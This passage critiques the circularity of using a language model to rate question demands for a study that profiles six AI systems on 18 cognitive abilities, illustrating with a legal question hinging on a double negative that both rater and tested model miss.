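Using a language model to label questions for other language models may also be circular. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, which profiles six AI systems on 18 abilities, raises this concern about its own ratings, but answers that the rating model only applies rubrics written by experts and that such ratings agree well with human ones. This defence is reasonable, but the rating model could still miss the same things as the models under test. Suppose the answer to a legal question depends on a double negative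 that both models miss. The rating model will record a low demand for understanding language, the tested model will get the question wrong, and the analysis will wrongly attribute the error to poor knowledge of law. An expert who read the failed questions would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.
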